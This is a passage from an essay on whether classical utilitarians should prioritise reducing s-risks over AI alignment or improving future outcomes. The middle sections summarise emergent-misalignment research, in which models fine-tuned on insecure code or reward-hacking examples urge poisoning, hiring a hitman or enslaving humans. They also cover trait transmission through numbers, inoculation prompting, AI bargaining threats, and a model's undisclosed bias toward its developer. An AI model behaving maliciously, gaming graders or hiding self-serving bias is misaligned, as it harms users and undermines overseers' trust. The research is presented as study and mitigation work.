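Counting only the people who set out to reduce s-risks may greatly understate the effort. DiGiovanni gives the example of political polarization, which many people already work to reduce because they want better government. Reducing it arguably makes s-risks less likely too. Similarly, 80,000 Hours says that few researchers try to prevent ageing itself, and that most of the progress probably comes from the rest of biomedical research. 80,000 Hours usually leaves such indirect effort out of its head counts and instead lowers its estimate of tractability, since other people will already have tried many of the promising approaches.

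The more of this effort there is, the further the factor of 20 falls. Suppose a tenth of the work on alignment and control prevents futures worse than extinction as effectively as dedicated work does. This is equivalent to adding 100 people to the 50 in the s-risk field, which lowers the factor from 20 to 6.7. An extra s-risk worker is then 1.8 times as valuable as an extra alignment worker, or about 1.6 times if the alignment worker's contribution to preventing these futures is also counted. If the share were a quarter, the factor would fall to 3.3 and the extra alignment worker would be more valuable.

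DiGiovanni replies that people with other goals are unlikely to take some of the best opportunities. For instance, he thinks preventing conflict between powerful AI systems is more neglected than alignment. 80,000 Hours likewise thinks only some of the AI risk work it recommends is directly relevant to s-risks.

But some topics that s-risk researchers choose soon become popular with other researchers. The Center on Long-Term Risk contributed to the first paper on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave maliciously more generally. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published follow-up work, so far more people now work on this topic than the head count includes. The figure of 20 applies in full only to projects that nobody else would do.

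### Work that people will do later

Baumann notes that s-risks are less neglected than they look if future people will work on them. Research that nobody does now may get done later anyway. In that case, an extra researcher today only produces the result sooner, which helps if it would otherwise have come too late.

Suppose the relevant measure is all the work people do in the ten years before advanced AI settles how the future will go. If 1,000 people work on alignment throughout, they contribute 10,000 years of work. If the s-risk field grows quickly and averages 250 people, it contributes 2,500 years. The ratio of alignment work to s-risk work then falls from 20 to 4, and the advantage of s-risk work falls to 1.1. If both fields grow by the same proportion, the ratio stays at 20.

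Baumann replies that future people will work on s-risks only if they care about them. He distinguishes outcomes that are bad for everyone from outcomes that only a minority who care strongly about animals or artificial minds would consider bad. An AI that killed everyone and then ran miserable simulations would be the first kind, and plenty of people will want to stop it for their own sake. A rich society that exploited vast numbers of digital workers might be the second kind. The people in charge would have no selfish reason to object, so a classical utilitarian should expect less help preventing it.

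### Neglect as a warning

A field may be small because well-informed people considered it and saw little they could do. 80,000 Hours says that neglect is a good sign only if others have bad reasons for staying away, and it emphasises one such reason, that they don't value the problem. It cites an argument that someone who cares about a problem X times as much as the average person should expect to have X times as much impact, by her own values, by working on it. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* adds that neglect is only weak evidence when other people are well informed and fairly rational and have similar values.

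This makes the small number of s-risk workers less encouraging for a classical utilitarian than for someone with a suffering-focused view, who can explain it by saying that most people don't share their values. That doesn't explain why other classical utilitarians chose to work on extinction. Suppose that 1,050 people who all weighed happiness and suffering equally had divided themselves between the two problems so as to do the most good on the hopeful forecast. If 1,000 worked on extinction and 50 on s-risks, that would mean they thought s-risk work was about 18 per cent as tractable as extinction work, which is exactly the break-even figure.

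The actual split probably doesn't reflect such a careful judgement, because so few people have studied s-risks. Baumann suspects that some people dismiss s-risks out of wishful thinking, since very bad futures are depressing to think about. He also thinks the research often requires relatively rare skills, which would keep the field small even if the work were valuable. A new field is also worth exploring partly because it may prove more tractable than expected.

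Another commenter on the tractability post met a more practical obstacle when he looked into adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors. He rejected it because he couldn't find a single organisation to fund. S-risk donors do have organisations to fund, though perhaps only a few. Would-be researchers may have more trouble finding a place. The Center on Long-Term Risk received a record number of applications for its 2025 summer fellowship and took four people, keeping the group small so that each would get good mentoring. Anyone who takes a place that an equally good applicant would have filled adds much less than the formula implies.

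There may also be nothing useful to do about s-risks yet. The post gives the example of teleportation, which no one researches because the laws of physics may forbid it and no one has a plan for achieving it. Suppose a classical utilitarian thinks there is an even chance that s-risk work is equally hopeless, and that otherwise it is as tractable as alignment. This halves the advantage of s-risk work from 5.5 to 2.8. If this were her only doubt, she would have to be at least 82 per cent confident that the work is hopeless before alignment came out ahead. She could be less confident if she had other doubts too. For example, alignment comes out slightly ahead if there is an even chance that s-risk work is hopeless and a tenth of alignment work also counts towards s-risks.

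### Other neglected problems

The argument from neglect doesn't require giving suffering extra weight, because the s-risk field has about a twentieth as many workers whether a person's N-ratio is 1 or 100. But the argument isn't specific to suffering, so it also favours every other neglected problem with as much at stake. 80,000 Hours says the number of people working on many other risks is "in the tens", and Baumann points out that few people work on helping wild animals or invertebrates. On the hopeful forecast, if another problem had 50 workers, the same tractability, and half as much at stake as extinction, an extra person would do 1.8 times as much good there as in s-risk work.

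Some topics within alignment are also neglected. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to look better than a broad one, so comparing s-risks with all of alignment may be unfair. If 100 of the 1,000 people in alignment worked on a topic that accounted for a fifth of what is at stake, an extra person on that topic would do twice as much good as the alignment average suggests. The advantage of s-risk work over that topic would then be a factor of 2.8 instead of 5.5.

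Any advantage of working on s-risks also shrinks as more people do so. On the hopeful forecast, with equal tractability and 1,000 people still in alignment, the advantage would disappear once the s-risk field reached about 275 people. A classical utilitarian who accepted every step of the argument would therefore want the field to grow to about five times its present size, but remain much smaller than alignment.

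## Whether work today can make the worst AI outcomes less likely

The small size of the s-risk field is an advantage only if its researchers can achieve something. On the hopeful forecast, an extra person does more good there than in alignment only if s-risk work is at least about 18 per cent as tractable as alignment work. Nobody has measured their relative tractability. People who think s-risk work is tractable enough argue mainly that the goals of the first powerful AI systems could last a very long time and that researchers can influence those goals now.

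### Goals that last

Lukas Gloor admits that s-risks are hard to target. Preventing extinction from AI requires foreseeing how powerful AI will arrive, while preventing an s-risk also seems to require foreseeing what happens afterwards, in a drastically changed world. He answers that agents predictably keep pursuing their goals in a wide range of circumstances, so whoever shapes the goals of the first powerful AI systems can influence the distant future without forecasting it in detail.

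DiGiovanni explains why those goals might not change. An AI that judges plans by its current goals will usually favor successors that share them, because a successor with other goals would do worse by those standards. If one AI could outcompete the rest and stop people from interfering, the world might enter what he calls a persistent state, which lasts for a very long time or forever. People today would then need to predict only which persistent state their work makes more likely and which states are more prone to s-risks. He concedes that the second prediction may be very hard.

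If an AI's goals persisted, mistakes would become permanent too. But the goals may not persist, since several AIs might share power, or their goals might drift as developers retrain them. A researcher would then have to predict how the AIs would compete and change, which is the kind of forecast Gloor hopes to avoid.

DiGiovanni also suggests that ruling out the worst outcomes may be easier than full alignment. An aligned AI has to do what people intend even in untested situations, while avoiding the worst outcomes might take only coarse changes to an AI's preferences, such as removing any desire to hurt others. Someone who expects alignment to fail can still attempt these changes. But developers may solve easy problems anyway, so DiGiovanni adds that such problems deserve priority only if people with no special interest in s-risks might leave them unsolved.

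Suppose s-risk work is as tractable as alignment if three conditions hold, and useless otherwise. The goals of early AI systems must persist, researchers must be able to tell which goals are dangerous, and nobody else would have fixed the problem in time. If each condition has an independent 50 per cent chance of holding, s-risk work is in expectation 12.5 per cent as tractable as alignment, which is too low for a classical utilitarian to prioritize it under the hopeful forecast. If each has a 60 per cent chance, the figure is 21.6 per cent, which is just high enough. Modest differences in optimism about each condition can therefore change a classical utilitarian's choice.

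### Keeping goals far from disastrous ones

In the simplest near miss, described earlier, an error reverses an AI's goal, so it uses what it has learned about human suffering to cause it. Other errors could be just as bad. DiGiovanni describes an AI that cares about sentient minds and creates as many as it can, but they suffer because its conception of happiness is flawed.

Yudkowsky's essay on hyperexistential risk recommends keeping an AI's design far from any design that would lead to astronomical suffering, so that no single error could turn the intended design into a disastrous one. One way to do this is to give the AI a narrow task. If an AI's only goal is to design a good factory, reversing the goal produces a terrible factory, because the goal contains no measure of suffering to reverse. Gloor likewise thinks using AI for a restricted task carries very different risks from teaching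 it human values.

The narrow design may also make the best futures less likely, because the AI would not be trying to create them. Suppose an AI that has learned human values gives a 60 per cent chance of a vast good future and a 1 per cent chance of a vast bad one, while a narrow AI gives 50 per cent and 0.1 per cent. If these futures are worth +1 and −1 and all others 0, the first AI has an expected value of 0.59 and the second 0.499. A classical utilitarian should choose the first, and only someone with an N-ratio above about 11 should choose the second. The narrow AI looks better to the classical utilitarian if people can use it to get through a dangerous period and then decide, with more time and knowledge, whether to build an AI that has learned human values.

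### Preventing malice

An AI could also seek suffering because it is sadistic or because it is spiteful, meaning willing to accept a loss to harm others. DiGiovanni notes that this could happen without anyone intending it. Training might select for such traits, as evolution did in some humans, or an AI might pick up vengeful habits by imitating human writing. He cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot as an example of such imitation.

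Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* proposes studying these traits through "personas", collections of traits that tend to occur together in a model's training text. Rewarding one trait in a collection during training may bring out the others. This could help where developers can't correct a behaviour directly. For instance, it is hard to train a model never to cheat, because that requires tests on which cheating is impossible. Developers might do better by encouraging a persona with no inclination to cheat.

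The agenda treats alignment as a matter of degree. If an AI ends up misaligned, the Center would rather it were indifferent than malicious, cooperative than uncooperative, and confined to Earth than spreading through space.

A classical utilitarian should agree, but this work may gain her less than it did in the four-future model. In that model, a future saved from being vastly bad was as good, on average, as other surviving futures. But if researchers make an AI indifferent instead of malicious and it still kills everyone, the resulting future is worth about zero. If extinction replaced all the vastly bad futures on the hopeful forecast in this way, the gain would be 0.009 instead of 0.0135. Extinction would then have 5.4 times as much at stake, and s-risk work would have to be about 27 per cent as tractable as alignment to match it, so the 21.6 per cent in the earlier example would no longer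 be enough. On the mediocre forecast the correction hardly matters, because the other surviving futures are worth little more than zero.

### Experiments on malicious behaviour

*Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues, provides some evidence that malice can appear in an AI model without anyone intending it. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and adds new ones. In the original experiment, the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further. They used 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it.

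The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as intended. But 20 per cent of its answers to open-ended questions unrelated to programming, on topics such as boredom, marriage and ruling the world, were also misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. It wrote that AIs should enslave humans, and suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50 per cent with the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero with weaker models.

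Betley and colleagues ran three controls to find the cause. They trained one model on secure code, another to comply with harmful requests, and a third on the same insecure code but with users who had explicitly asked for it, such as for teaching. None of the three became broadly misaligned in the same way. Because the third model was trained on identical code, the researchers suspect that the misalignment depends on the intention the training examples seem to reveal. A model that learns to sabotage unsuspecting users may also take on other traits of someone who would do that.

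Other training data can have similar effects. Betley and colleagues asked a model with "evil" instructions to continue number sequences, then removed the instructions and trained GPT-4o on the numbers. The trained model was misaligned mainly when questions were formatted like the training data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* found that numbers from a misaligned model could pass on misalignment even after researchers removed those with bad associations, such as 666. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), bad medical, risky financial and reckless sports advice have all produced the effect, in three families of models. A single, very small addition to a model's weights can be enough to cause it.

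The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page summarises two experiments in which the training data looked harmless. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on more than a thousand examples of a model exploiting flaws in the grading of small tasks, such as writing poems. The trained model then wrote fantasies about a dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands. In the other experiment, training GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture led to misaligned answers 15.9 per cent of the time.

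Researchers have also found partial remedies, such as inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove it afterwards. In a simple test, researchers trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the model answered in English, but still in capitals. Because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, training changed the model's general habits less. The method also reduced emergent misalignment. A later version replaces the instruction with a removable set of weights, and the Center reports promising results across nine setups and five model families. But how much it helps is very uncertain, and suppressing an unwanted trait more strongly usually means losing more of the wanted one.

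### Why these results don't measure s-risk

We can't infer how likely a model is to cause an s-risk from the fact that it gives misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time. That percentage depends on which questions the researchers chose and how they phrased them. Asking for answers in the form of Python code raised the rate in every model trained on insecure code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that misalignment was broad but uneven across questions.

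Most of the answers also describe harms unlike those of an s-risk. Advice to poison a husband is vicious, but following it would kill one person rather than create lasting suffering. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and "non-goal-directed". An s-risk from malice would require an AI that kept pursuing suffering for a long time, had the power to create it on a vast scale, and could create minds able to feel it. A test of spite would also have to show that the AI would give up something it wanted to hurt someone. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Measurement Research Agenda* lists tendencies that seem more relevant, such as making large threats, escalating conflicts, and recommending heavy punishments for wrongdoers.

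The results may not apply to future systems either. Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025), who defend this line of research in *A Case for Model Persona Research*, call it a bet that the first powerful systems will resemble today's. They list several ways the bet could fail, for example if heavy training pushes every successful AI towards the same traits whatever persona it started with, or if superintelligent AIs have personalities unlike anything human. They reply that they aren't sure what else researchers could study today that would be much more likely to apply to future AIs.

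The experiments weaken MacAskill's argument that terrible futures are unlikely because almost nobody wants them. The researchers who trained these models did not ask for a hitman or a dictatorship, and some of the training data contained nothing openly harmful, so training can produce malice that nobody requested. The experiments don't show how often this happens in ordinary development. In a 2026 study of unmodified models, Betley and other colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 rated the AI bubble as less likely to pop when a user was considering an investment in Anthropic, its developer, than in OpenAI. This preference was unintended and mostly undisclosed, but it wasn't malicious.

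### Making conflict less harmful

Even AIs without malice might carry out threats against each other. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example of how bargaining could fail. Two AIs want the same resource, and each can bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of it. If each learns what the other has done only after a delay, both may make the commitment. The demands then add up to 120 per cent, and neither successor can back down.

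A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. In one version, the parties bargain as before but agree that if they fail, they will simulate a war and accept its result instead of fighting a real one. (The simulation would have to leave out soldiers who can suffer.)

Another version uses surrogate goals. Suppose a blackmailer might threaten to torture people whom an AI wants to protect. The AI could build a successor that cares slightly more about preventing something harmless, such as the manufacture of a certain metal disc. The blackmailer would then do better to threaten to make the discs. If the successor gives in as often as the original AI would have, neither side loses bargaining power. If it refuses, the blackmailer carries out the threat by making discs, which causes no suffering.

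Unlike many ways of settling disputes, safe Pareto improvements don't require the parties to agree on what is fair. But they can fail because they make conflict less harmful to the parties. If losing a simulated war is less bad for an AI than losing a real one, it may demand 60 per cent where it would otherwise have demanded 50. The other side will foresee this and may refuse to take part. The parties might also insist on different safe Pareto improvements, which would recreate the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues have shown that the parties can avoid these problems under certain conditions, including that each can verify how the other would have responded to different commitments. Researchers don't yet know whether real AIs would meet those conditions.

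DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use such methods by default. If they would do so 90 per cent of the time anyway, research can help only in the remaining 10 per cent. But he worries that developers or early AIs might rule the methods out by mistake. Suppose a company, as a precaution, forbids its AI to change its own values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The company could add an exception for this case with little downside.

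This work had only just begun as of summer 2026. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on whether existing models make commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, and says that a shortage of researchers is holding the work back. For a classical utilitarian, avoiding conflict has an advantage over making a hostile AI indifferent, because a successful bargain can do much more than avoid suffering. It can also leave both parties free to create happiness with their resources.

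### Whether ordinary alignment research already does this

If alignment research already prevents the worst outcomes, dedicated s-risk work adds little. The two clearly overlap to some extent, because an uncontrolled AI might run vast numbers of simulations that contain suffering or start conflicts, and keeping AI under human control would remove some of the routes to an s-risk. Max Daniel also said in a talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk that some technical AI safety and policy work reduces both extinction risks and s-risks.

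Daniel uses a toy example to show that a measure can greatly reduce suffering while doing little to prevent extinction. In it, developers ensure that a superintelligent AI shuts down by default after 1,000 years. The AI would still have plenty of time to kill everyone. But if it would otherwise have kept miserable minds running for a billion years, the shutdown would cut the duration of their suffering by a factor of a million. A classical utilitarian would change the design so that, if the AI were helping to run a happy civilisation, its people could cancel the shutdown.

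DiGiovanni doubts that alignment work is robustly good for reducing s-risks, because alignment could also make some of them more likely. He argues that an AI that does what people want may exploit digital minds if people don't care about them, or spread life through space without preventing its suffering. A cruel dictator could do far more harm with an AI that obeyed him. And partial progress on alignment could lead to near misses instead of failures that have nothing to do with human values.

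Gloor thinks it is hard to tell whether an extra alignment researcher raises or lowers s-risks. AI companies would try to align their systems whether or not altruists helped, so near misses could happen either way. The extra researcher might cause a near miss by bringing a hopeless design close to success, or prevent one by finding the last error. Because these effects are indirect, Gloor expects them to be smaller than those of work aimed directly at s-risks. He proposes combining the two kinds of work so that together they reduce s-risks.

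This dispute matters less to a classical utilitarian than to someone with a strongly suffering-focused view. Suppose alignment research lowers the chance of failure from 20 per cent to 10 per cent, but raises the share of failures that are near misses from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100. The chance of a near miss then rises from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. If success is worth 0.5 on average, a near miss −1 and any other failure 0, the research adds 0.05 in expected value through more successes and subtracts 0.001 through more near misses. Only someone with an N-ratio above 50 would want to stop it. A classical utilitarian can therefore support alignment research even if it makes s-risks more likely, and still want somebody to work on preventing near misses.

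Alignment researchers might be well placed to do some of this work. Gloor points out that the first s-risk researchers chose the subject because of their values rather than their technical skills. Alignment researchers know more about how AI systems work, and he thinks those who enjoy thinking about long-term strategy may be the best placed to notice when a safeguard becomes practical. Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* also says that many promising technical measures against s-risks depend on AI safety researchers, AI companies and government institutes. A classical utilitarian who works on alignment could therefore contribute without changing careers.

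### Unpredictable effects

DiGiovanni gives two replies to sceptics who doubt that anyone can predict how work today will affect suffering millions of years from now. First, people can aim at persistent states, so they need only predict events up to the point when the world enters one. Second, people who can't identify the right measure today can help those who come later, who will know more but have less time. They could write down what makes s-risks more likely, or train researchers. This could also go wrong, because they would have to guess what will help later generations reduce suffering rather than increase it.

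These replies only partly solve the problem. DiGiovanni also co-wrote *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), about what altruists should do when they can't tell which of two actions would be better overall. The paper suggests setting aside the individuals whose interests give no clear answer and choosing by the effects on everyone else. Because the individuals we know least about mostly live in the far future, it concludes that this approach favours helping people in the near term. Anyone who accepts the approach has reason to doubt s-risk work and any other project they value mainly for its distant effects.

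Work to prevent extinction has an advantage here, because extinction is the clearest example of a persistent state. But a classical utilitarian still has to predict whether a surviving civilisation would be good, so she can't treat unpredictability as an objection only to s-risk work.

### Choosing risks for their severity

Gloor also criticises how the field began. Researchers usually start with a problem and look for a solution, but he and others started from the thought that certain outcomes would be overwhelmingly bad, and then looked for ways they might happen. This method doesn't ensure that the outcomes they found are likely or preventable.

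It also encourages overestimates. Suppose each of ten scenarios has a true probability of one in a thousand, but estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The scenario that looks most probable may appear to have a probability of one in a hundred, and researchers who focus on it will think it is unusually probable. This mistake could change a classical utilitarian's decision, which on the hopeful forecast can depend on whether a risk is 3 per cent or 0.3 per cent.

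The Center's more recent choices partly address this criticism. It says that no specific path to catastrophe seems particularly likely, and that it chose to study personas because the results could be useful in many scenarios. This is a better reason than severity alone, but such broad usefulness is still hard to check. Gloor suggests that it may be too early for some of the work. Alignment research became easier once people could see what kind of AI they were dealing with, and research on particular safeguards against s-risks may have to wait for the same reason. If so, a few people watching for opportunities could be more useful than a large research programme now.

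### Measures that backfire

Any measure that influences the far future could also make it worse. In its 2025 review, the Center on Long-Term Risk says that many intuitive approaches have unintended consequences, and that it is developing tools to judge whether measures, including its own, would reduce or increase s-risks.

Campaigning for concern about more kinds of beings could protect digital minds from exploitation. DiGiovanni warns that it could also lead future people to create far more digital minds, some with miserable lives, and that it could make a near miss in AI alignment worse by giving the AI more kinds of beings to harm. A classical utilitarian would be less troubled by the extra minds if most of them were happy, but would still have the same reason to fear a near miss.

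A targeted measure changes only a few things, so researchers are more likely to foresee its side effects, but it may achieve nothing if they have misunderstood the situation. A broad measure, such as strengthening democratic institutions, depends less on any single theory, but it affects so many things that its total effect is harder to estimate. DiGiovanni says it is unclear which kind is better.

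Some researchers borrow the idea of a risk factor from medicine. A doctor can advise a patient to stop smoking without knowing which disease the patient would otherwise get. Similarly, sadistic leaders, hostile rivalries, races between AI developers and indifference to powerless beings could contribute to many s-risks. The worst outcomes may need several of these at once. If the total risk were proportional to the product of three factors, halving any one would halve the risk, and halving all three would cut it to an eighth. Since the first improvements to each factor are probably the easiest, reducing all of them somewhat would usually make more sense than trying to eliminate one.

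This approach doesn't require predicting a particular catastrophe, but it does require knowing what reduces a risk factor. It also suits a classical utilitarian, because hostile rivalries and races between developers raise the risk of extinction too. DiGiovanni recommends that AI companies coordinate their safety work, protect their systems from theft, and put checks on their own leaders. Many people already want these things for other reasons, so an extra s-risk worker may add less here than on a more obscure problem.

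### What a symmetric view can support

Some measures would prevent suffering by preventing the future in which it would occur. Preventing space settlement, for example, would rule out both factory farms and happy civilisations across the galaxy. Suppose a measure turned a tenth of vast good futures and a tenth of vast bad ones into futures with zero value. The good it destroyed would be 50 times as great as the harm it prevented on the hopeful forecast, and 2.5 times as great on the mediocre one. A classical utilitarian should oppose such measures unless she thinks vast bad futures are at least as likely as vast good ones.

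DiGiovanni gives a practical reason for people with suffering-focused views to avoid them too. If one group lobbies against space exploration and another lobbies for it, their efforts may cancel out, so both would do better to compromise. For instance, they might agree to allow settlement with protection for the minds it creates. Helping humanity reach animals that may already be suffering on other planets would also give it more power to cause suffering, so he thinks it safer to make future people more willing to help those animals if they settle space anyway.

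A classical utilitarian can much more easily support surrogate goals, safeguards against cruel leaders, and training that removes spite, because a good future doesn't need torture threats, sadistic rulers or spiteful AIs. She can also support norms against causing severe suffering. She has less reason to promote suffering-focused ethics, because it might persuade later generations to give up a great deal of happiness.

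She may still accept a lower chance of a vast good future, given survival, in exchange for eliminating vast bad futures. On the hopeful forecast, she could accept a fall from 50 per cent to about 48.5 per cent, but no further. On the mediocre forecast, she could accept a fall from 5 per cent to about 2.9 per cent.

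## Whether making the best futures likelier would do more good

S-risk work has so far competed mainly with preventing extinction, but a classical utilitarian could also try to turn middling futures into excellent ones. She doesn't have to value happiness above suffering to do so. On both forecasts in the four-future model, humanity could easily survive and end up with a middling future.

### Upside-focused and downside-focused views

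In 2018 Lukas Gloor proposed sorting ethical views by what they recommend in practice. On his terms, a view is downside-focused if, given the facts, it mainly recommends making bad outcomes less likely, and upside-focused if it mainly recommends pursuing good ones. He illustrated the difference with four futures that all last equally long:

- Business as usual: Earth stays as it is, with its poverty, disease and factory farms, and nobody suffers anywhere else.
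- Astronomical suffering: life or machines spread through space, and 90 per cent of a vast population suffers at medium intensity and 10 per cent strongly or unbearably. There is little or no happiness.
- Small paradise: suffering has ended and everyone is always happy, but only on Earth.
- Astronomical paradise: the same happiness spreads across as many galaxies as possible.

On a downside-focused view, the largest gap in value is between astronomical suffering and the other three futures, while on an upside-focused view it is between astronomical paradise and the other three. An upside-focused person may not consider the small paradise especially good. If 1 per cent of the people in the astronomical paradise lived in constant misery, an upside-focused person would still rank it near the top, but someone with a weakly downside-focused view would rank it about level with business as usual.

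Gloor argues that people who want to reduce suffering should prevent s-risks rather than build utopias. Suppose business as usual and astronomical suffering each have a 10 per cent chance. Turning every business-as-usual future into a paradise without suffering would prevent less suffering than lowering the chance of astronomical suffering by one percentage point. A classical utilitarian can agree, but she would compare s-risk work with turning business as usual into an astronomical paradise. If the happiness there were as plentiful and intense as the suffering in the bad future, she would value raising the chance of that paradise by one percentage point about as much as lowering the chance of astronomical suffering by the same amount.

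Gloor counts classical utilitarianism as upside-focused because he thinks there is more happiness left to create than expected suffering left to prevent. If the future looked very bad and filling it with happiness looked hopeless, he would classify the same view as downside-focused. A reader objected that the labels group views oddly, since a classical utilitarian and someone who gives suffering slightly more weight will agree about nearly every outcome. That is true, but the labels do separate what a person values from what she should work on.

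He estimates that views switch to a downside focus at an N-ratio of very roughly 100 between extreme suffering and optimized happiness, compared with 1 for a classical utilitarian. To be cautious, he also mentioned 1,000.

The threshold is high even though Gloor doesn't expect paradise. He estimates that a realistic version of it, with near-maximal happiness and some suffering, is about 40 times less likely than the wide range of futures in which somebody settles space but there is much less happiness. His own reasoning suggested a factor of 100, but he lowered it because other people are more optimistic. He has little faith in human foresight. He says he might raise his estimate to as much as 10 per cent if, for example, many countries outlawed factory farming within a few decades, especially for reasons other than cost. He also considers futures as bad as his astronomical suffering scenario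 very rare.

A factor of 40 implies about a 2.4 per cent chance that settling space leads to something close to paradise. That is roughly half the 5 per cent chance of a vast good future on the mediocre forecast, although the model's figure is conditional only on humanity's survival.

### How much is at stake in middling futures

In the model, a middling future is worth 0 and a vast good one is worth +1, so turning every middling future into a vast good one would raise expected value by the probability of a middling future.

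| | Hopeful forecast | Mediocre forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a middling future, given survival | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| Total at stake in middling futures | 0.441 | 0.837 |
| Total at stake in bad futures | 0.0135 | 0.0189 |
| Middling futures relative to bad ones | about 33 times | about 44 times |
| Total at stake in extinction | 0.049 | 0.003 |

Preventing bad futures still does more good per percentage point of probability. On the hopeful forecast, moving one point out of bad futures does about 1.5 times as much good as moving one from middling futures to good ones, and on the mediocre forecast about 1.05 times as much. But the hopeful forecast gives middling futures a 44% probability and bad futures only 0.9%, so there is far more room to improve middling futures than to prevent bad ones.

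The mediocre forecast seemed to favour s-risk work because it lowered the total at stake in extinction by a factor of 16, but it also nearly doubles the total at stake in middling futures. Someone who loses confidence that survival leads to anything wonderful therefore has a reason to stop prioritising extinction, but not yet a reason to choose s-risks instead. The probability of bad futures given survival would have to be about 19 per cent for them to have as much at stake as middling ones if good futures stayed at 50 per cent, or about 45 per cent if good futures stayed at 5 per cent.

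Giving suffering enough extra weight would reverse the ranking. The two totals are equal if a vast bad future is valued at between −46 and −49, depending on the forecast. This is about half of Gloor's 100, although he reached his number by judgement rather than from a model like this one. In the comparison with extinction, a value of −4.5 was enough to make the totals equal on the hopeful forecast.

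### How narrow the target is

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues for improving futures that are already good. In 2022 he thought the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1 per cent of its potential. He later raised this estimate to about 10 per cent, then settled on 5 to 10 per cent. Even at 10 per cent, the future would miss nine tenths of its potential value.

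In one essay in the series, Moorhouse and MacAskill give a simple model of how so much value could be lost. They suppose that the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If there are five factors, a future can do well on four and still lose nearly all its value because of the fifth. Only one future in a thousand is then worth more than about 0.48, and three quarters are worth less than about 0.034. The average is about 0.03, or roughly 6.5 per cent of the one-in-a-thousand value.

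Classical utilitarians set no limit on how much happiness is worth having, so by their standard especially few futures come close to the best feasible one. To come close, civilisation would have to use most of the resources within its reach, and use them almost as efficiently as possible to produce happiness. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that the best experiences are far better than almost all others. In one preliminary survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If experiences vary even more among future minds, a universe of free and contented people could still contain only a small fraction of the happiness that the same resources could have produced.

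A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against imagining futures that achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible as hollow or barren. Our own world with all the harm and pain removed might be one of them. When choosing between projects, though, a classical utilitarian has to compare that world with what could have existed instead.

She also can't assume that s-risk work is the more neglected option here, as it was in the comparison with alignment. MacAskill thinks improving the future is more neglected than survival, both in the wider world and among people motivated by longtermism. On the hopeful forecast, if 50 people worked on making good futures better and 50 on s-risks, s-risk work would have to be 33 times as tractable to do more good. If the two were equally tractable and 50 people still worked on s-risks, s-risk work would do more good only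 if more than about 1,600 people were already working on making good futures better.

MacAskill considers tractability the weakest part of his case, which is why he claims only that improving the future is roughly as high a priority as ensuring survival, not a higher one.

### Futures of negative value

MacAskill allows that s-risks might be the top priority, but in a footnote he says he suspects, though he is "far from certain", that making the best futures likelier generally matters more. He expects people to miss opportunities to create good things more often than they create bad ones. He also thinks s-risks are hard to reduce, and notes that this has led many people concerned about them to call themselves "clueless".

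His ranking doesn't depend on strict symmetry. Because he is uncertain about ethics, he gives bad things such as suffering about 4 to 10 times as much weight as good things such as happiness. In the four-future model, even with a weight of 10, about 4.6 times as much is at stake in middling futures as in bad ones, on either forecast.

A review, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, rightly criticises the model of multiplied factors for leaving out futures of negative value, since numbers between 0 and 1 can never have a negative product. Suppose one of the five factors is the average welfare of future minds, and it ranges evenly from −1 to 1. Half of all futures are then worse than nothing, and the average is zero. Improving the minds' welfare would raise that average, but making the future larger would not, because it enlarges the happy and the miserable versions alike.

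But enormous disasters remain rare even with negative values added. Because the factors are multiplied together, a future's misery can be vast only if it also scores highly on the other four, such as population size. Near-best futures are rare for the same reason.

Threats are the most worrying source of harm discussed in the series. In *Convergence and Compromise*, another of its essays, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a future in which people spend 1 per cent of all resources on carrying out the worst possible threats. On a classical utilitarian view, this would reduce an otherwise ideal future's value by only 2 percentage points. Someone who counted bad things 100 times as heavily would consider that future negative overall.

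That small loss assumes that everyone else uses the remaining 99 per cent ideally. If they use it so inefficiently that the future without threats would be worth only 1 per cent of the best feasible one, the happiness comes to 0.0099 and the suffering to 0.01. The suffering then slightly outweighs the happiness. This could happen because people who carry out threats aim for intense suffering, whereas people living ordinary happy lives are not trying to maximise happiness per joule. The harder it is to reach eutopia, the more easily a small amount of deliberately caused suffering could outweigh all the happiness.

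A classical utilitarian should find this alarming, but it doesn't settle her priorities. Preventing all the threats would gain about 0.01, and making the whole future ideal would gain about 1. She should work on the threats only if she can achieve a share of the first gain at least about a hundred times as large as the share she could achieve of the second.

### The Effective Altruism Forum's debate

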